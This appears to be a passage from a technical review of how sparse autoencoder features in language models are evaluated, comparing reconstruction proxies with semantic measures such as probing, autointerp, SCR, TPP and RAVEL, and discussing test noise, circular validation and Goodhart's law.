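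Enkhbayar tested 512 of the most active latents in an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. With q set to 10%, the test selected 129 latents, so at most 11 of the 512 had a W at or below the negative threshold.

The guarantee depends on the imitations being realistic, and they probably weren't. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, but an SAE latent is never negative and is often exactly zero. One selected latent fired on only 5% of the sentences, whereas a Gaussian imitation of it would be non-zero on essentially all of them. The 10% figure is therefore approximate, and the paper gives no direct check of how far off it might be.

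Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but a latent could miss the threshold for other reasons. A latent for legal terms could be monosemantic and still have nothing to do with whether someone liked a film. Two latents that carry the same information about sentiment could also both miss the threshold, because each adds little once the other is known. Enkhbayar treats the latents with the most negative W as misleading, but chance alone should produce some negative values with this method.

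Selection by a knockoff test doesn't show that a latent is meaningful either. Kantamneni and colleagues' punctuation latent, which helped to identify ChatGPT's writing, was really associated with the labels in their data set, so the test could correctly select it. A latent in an untrained network that fires only on the word "terrible" could pass a test for sentiment in the same way. It would be a true discovery about film reviews, even though the network had learned nothing about them.

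## Do better proxy scores predict better semantic scores?

Researchers usually choose among trained SAEs that differ in design, width or sparsity, rather than between a trained SAE and a random one. A proxy is only useful if it helps with that choice. One way to test whether it does is to train many SAEs, score each on the proxies and on semantic measures, and compare the rankings.

The usual comparison is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between an SAE's ranks on two measures and there are n SAEs, the correlation is

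ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If four SAEs rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on reconstruction and 2, 1, 4, 3 on probing, every rank differs by 1 and ρ is 0.6. Two unrelated rankings of four SAEs would reach 0.6 or more about 21% of the time, so this value is only weak evidence that the two measures agree.

Many semantic scores change with L0, so one design could look better than another only because it is sparser. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

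### Reconstruction and meaning across 200 SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between about 20 and 1,000. The SAEs learned from the same text in the same order, using activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. The suite has eight measures in four groups:

- **Reconstruction:** loss recovered.
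- **Interpretability:** the autointerp score.
- **Concept detection:** sparse probing and feature absorption.
- **Disentanglement:** RAVEL, which swaps single facts; SCR and TPP, which ablate latents and test classifiers; and unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents makes the model forget dangerous biology but little else.

On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs. But at L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Someone picking a design by reconstruction at equal sparsity would have rejected the one that did best on five of the eight measures.

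Reconstruction was still informative about large differences between designs. The original design, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, had the worst loss recovered and also scored worst on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. However, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest accuracy in single-latent probing.

Among the designs in between, the rankings could reverse. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, scored better on loss recovered than P-Anneal SAEs, which gradually replace the L1 penalty with one closer to L0. But P-Anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption.

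Changing the sparsity or width also moved the scores in different directions:

| Measure | Effect of a lower L0 | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Worse | Better |
| Autointerp | Often better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
| SCR | Sometimes best at moderate L0 | Worse for most designs, usually better for Matryoshka |

RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at L0 values above 400, well outside the range researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the number of active latents forces several concepts into each one. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and argue against combining the measures into a single score because the weights would be arbitrary.

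The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared at L0 values above 200, and Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR with Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the missing SCR advantage to the smaller model's weaker representation of the concepts tested, such as professions. The five measures also overlap, since SCR and TPP both involve ablating latents and absorption affects how well a single latent can do in probing. But Matryoshka SAEs led by a large margin, 30–40%, on SCR and absorption, and they also recovered true features best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. Together these results are good evidence that reconstruction at equal sparsity can rank designs wrongly.

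### Sparsity and medical images

The relation between sparsity and meaning can also change direction. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on activations from MedCLIP, a model of chest X-rays and their reports. They correlated each latent's activity with each medical label, then converted the sizes of the correlations into shares that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is 0 bits if a latent correlates with only one label and 2 bits if it correlates equally with four, so lower entropy means a more specific latent.

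Entropy generally fell as the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction improved, but it rose again at very low L0. Renzulli and colleagues suggest that the sparsest SAEs could no longer express enough, but they give no numerical estimate of the L0 below which entropy rises. The pattern agrees with the results of Klotz and colleagues, whose SAEs matched bird attributes best with 16 or 32 active latents. It also agrees with the argument that L0 should suit the data.

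The gain from using an SAE at all was small. Average entropy was 2.25 for the chosen SAE and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own dimensions, equivalent to spreading the correlation evenly over 4.8 labels instead of 5.2. Renzulli and colleagues chose that SAE for its low entropy, which favours it in the comparison. Entropy also ignores the strength of the correlations, so a latent whose only non-zero correlation is 0.02 gets a perfect score.

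Proxy and semantic scores sometimes improve together. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance and had higher autointerp scores. But the change in training text could have improved both scores independently, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction made the latents more meaningful.

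The examples also show that autointerp scores can miss differences in how useful latents are. O'Neill and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.91 to 1.00 for the medical SAE examples, which include latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste, and 0.91 to 0.99 for the Gemma Scope examples, which include latents for "often" and "get". A doctor would find the medical latents much more useful, but the scores barely differ.

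### Variation between repeated tests

All these comparisons depend on the semantic scores being accurate enough to rank SAEs. Chanin, who helped develop the suite, audited six of its measures. One is a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five data sets.

To measure noise, Chanin tested one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any variation came from the test. In this table, "top-50" means that the test ablates 50 latents:

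| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Relative variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Probing, original data sets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
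| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The right-hand column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for the difference to be convincing at the 95% level when each SAE is tested once, which is 3.93 times the standard deviation. A gap between TPP top-50 scores of 0.09 and 0.15, for example, could easily be noise. By the same formula, averaging three tests of each SAE would reduce the multiplier to about 2.3, rather than the 1.6 that Chanin gives.

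The largest findings, such as a 30–40% advantage on SCR, are well above this noise, but small differences in single-latent probing are not. Karvonen and colleagues had already noted that their probing scores fell within a narrow range and barely separated the designs.

RAVEL's cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but when one was higher the other tended to be lower. The final score, which averages the two, is therefore much more stable than either part and a much safer basis for comparison.

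### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, probing, autointerp and the final RAVEL score all improved, but SCR and TPP at top-500 declined, which would suggest that training made the SAEs worse.

The decline depended on how many latents the test ablated. TPP rose in all four SAEs at top-10 or below and fell in all four at top-50 or above, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about the same training run by ablating a different number of latents. SCR fell even at top-10 for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

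Chanin tested how well each measure separated the four SAEs by dividing the spread between their average scores by the fluctuation between checkpoints. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for the larger probing suite, and only 1.8 for autointerp. Reconstruction error is probably appealing in part because it separates SAEs so clearly, but it can still be a poor measure of whether their features are meaningful.

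If a semantic score falls while training minimises a proxy, the latents may be becoming less meaningful, or the test may be faulty. Telling which explanation is right requires data whose true features are known.

### Tests with known features

Chanin used the artificial data set SynthSAEBench-16k and 35 SAEs, covering five designs, each at seven L0 values. The main measure of quality was GT-MCC, the average match between the latents' directions and those of the true features.

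The SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. A human concept may correspond to several features ("the letter L" could be "capital L or lowercase l"), so the probing tasks included combinations of two or three features as well as single ones. Mixed tasks combined features the SAE should have learned with others it probably had not.

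| Measure | Latents used | Rank correlation with GT-MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, mixed concepts | 1, 4, 16 | +0.55, +0.65, +0.82 |
| TPP, common features | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, +0.46, +0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE | 10, 100, 500 | +0.42, +0.75, +0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 10, 100, 500 | +0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Probing did best. Its main weakness was that it couldn't distinguish good SAEs from better ones on easy tasks. With 16 latents and a single common feature, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

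TPP top-10 was unrelated to GT-MCC on features the SAEs should have learned. It did better on features they should not have learned, where a valid test should find little. SCR tracked GT-MCC at top-10 but ranked better SAEs lower at top-500.

Even at top-10, SCR had a serious fault, because 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary. Chanin built this dictionary with the correct directions and values for the 4,096 most common features. It scored lower possibly because a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted attribute. Ablating ten then also removes eight or nine unrelated latents, which may damage information the classifier needs, and ablating 500 would do far more damage.

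Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. The case against SCR top-500 is strong, because the score fell during training on real activations and ranked worse SAEs above better ones on artificial activations. The case against TPP top-500 is less clear, because the score correlated at +0.60 with GT-MCC but at −0.49 with GT-F1, which measures whether latents fire on the right inputs. Its decline during training could therefore partly reflect a real change in the SAEs.

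The audit also does not overturn the SCR results for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported SCR top-20, which still correlated positively with GT-MCC. Chanin found that the correlation for SCR top-10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 on altered versions of the artificial data, but each version had only five trained SAEs. At that sample size, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5, so this range is weaker evidence of instability than it appears.

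This test could not include autointerp or RAVEL because artificial features come with no text or language model. How well these two measures agree with the truth is therefore unknown, even though autointerp is the suite's only direct measure of whether latents are understandable.

Autointerp scores also have a high baseline. Karvonen and colleagues test each description on ten random texts and four on which the latent fires, and they use plain accuracy instead of EleutherAI's balanced accuracy, so a judge that rejected every text would usually score about 71%. Chanin ran a smaller version of the test and got 0.79 for a trained SAE and 0.69 for one with random weights and the same L0. Most of the trained SAE's score therefore gives no information about its latents.

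### Agreement on different and similar SAEs

A new SAE design is often a small change to an earlier one, so researchers need measures that can detect small improvements. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested subsets of latents the loss sampled at each step, from one to four.

The rank correlation between pairs of measures averaged 0.44 for the four deliberately different SAEs but only 0.08 for the similar ones. Even one-latent and ten-latent probing on the same data sets ranked the similar SAEs in partly opposite orders (rank correlation −0.4).

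The variants differed by clearly more than noise on only seven of the 34 scores: three reconstruction scores, the share of latents in use, two scores from the larger probing suite and the final RAVEL score. On SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, a different variant won with each training seed. This would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random, so it illustrates the noise more than it provides separate evidence for it.

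Noise alone could explain the low average correlation of 0.08, even if the measures assess the same quality. If two scores track exactly the same quality, but real differences between the SAEs account for only a tenth of the variance in each, their expected correlation is about 0.1. Less noisy tests might correlate much more strongly.

One disagreement was more consistent. With every seed, reconstruction error was lowest for the variant with one sampled subset, while probing with five latents on the 113 tasks favoured the variant with two. The choice of variant explained only about a quarter of the variance in that probing score, so this is suggestive at most. But choosing by the proxy would matter in a case like this, because the SAEs are similar and nothing else clearly separates them.

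### A measure tuned to match another measure

Researchers sometimes validate a new semantic measure by checking that it agrees with an existing one. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) do this in *CE-Bench* for a score that needs no language-model judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories with opposite meanings, such as one about an extremely powerful computer and one about a device that can't add two numbers.

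For each latent, let V₁ and V₂ be its average values on the two stories. The contrast is |V₁ − V₂|, which is high if the latent responds to the difference in meaning. The independence is the absolute difference between V₁ + V₂ and the average of that sum over all pairs, which is high if the latent responds to this subject in particular. Gulko and colleagues rescale both and take the highest value of each across all latents, C and I. The final score is

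C + I − αS,

where S appears to be the share of latents that are active, and α sets how much a less sparse SAE loses.

They chose α by comparing the results with the autointerp scores from Karvonen and colleagues' suite for 48 SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.55 with α = 0, 0.68 with α = 1 and 0.71 with α = 0.25, so they used 0.25. They then cite the 0.71 correlation as evidence that the measure is reliable.

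This is circular, because they adjusted the measure to produce the agreement that is supposed to validate it. They don't report checking the result on a separate set of SAEs. With only one weight to adjust, overfitting is probably modest, and the correlation of 0.55 without the sparsity term is fairer evidence. But they also used the same agreement to compare ways of combining latents. Taking the highest value gave 0.71, while averaging gave 0.58. A score based on the most responsive latents is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

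The choice of target is a bigger problem. Gulko and colleagues call the autointerp scores "ground truth", but they come from a language-model judge and have not passed a test against known features. If autointerp overrates latents for single words, a measure tuned to match it will tend to do the same. The comparison also left out Matryoshka SAEs, for which Gulko and colleagues had no scores to match. Reconstruction and semantic scores diverged most for these SAEs.

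Including S also makes the score useless for testing sparsity as a proxy. If two SAEs have the same C and I, the one with fewer active latents gets the higher score by definition, whatever its latents mean.

### Why strong optimisation can break a correlation

A correlation across many SAEs may be weaker among the best ones. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of a meaning score and an independent, irrelevant factor, both normally distributed with equal variance. The proxy's correlation with meaning is 0.71 across all SAEs, but only 0.38 among the tenth with the highest proxy scores, because those SAEs differ much less on the proxy. Researchers who compare only leading designs face the same problem.

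In that example, choosing the SAE with the highest proxy score would still make sense, because its expected meaning is above average. Training on the proxy is riskier because it can raise the score in new ways, and the loss doesn't distinguish those that add meaning from those that remove it. For example, lowering a high L0 may first switch off latents that contribute little. Once those are gone, an SAE can become sparser by absorbing a general concept into specific ones. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

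A panel of SAEs may cover only one side of the point where more sparsity stops helping. Suppose latents are most meaningful at an L0 of 50. Sparser SAEs would then score better in a panel with L0 values from 50 to 400, and worse in a panel with values from 5 to 50. The correlation from the first panel would be correct for those SAEs, but it would not justify choosing an L0 of 5.

Correlations can also depend on properties that ordinary training happens to keep together. On the artificial data, probing accuracy was a good guide to whether the latents' directions were correct, although probing never uses those directions. In a trained SAE, latents that fire at the right times usually also have good directions. Chanin broke this link by shuffling the directions among the latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B:

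| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.697 | 0.290 |

As with frozen decoders, probing and autointerp missed the damage. SCR detected it, despite its faults elsewhere. Optimising an SAE for probing accuracy alone would not reward correct directions, so the correlation found among ordinary SAEs might not hold for it.

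Semantic measures can also become proxies if researchers optimise for them. In Karvonen and colleagues' panel, adding latents raised autointerp scores and increased absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Someone who chose the width by autointerp alone would pick the wider SAE, whose latents are easier to describe but more often fail to activate when their concept is present.
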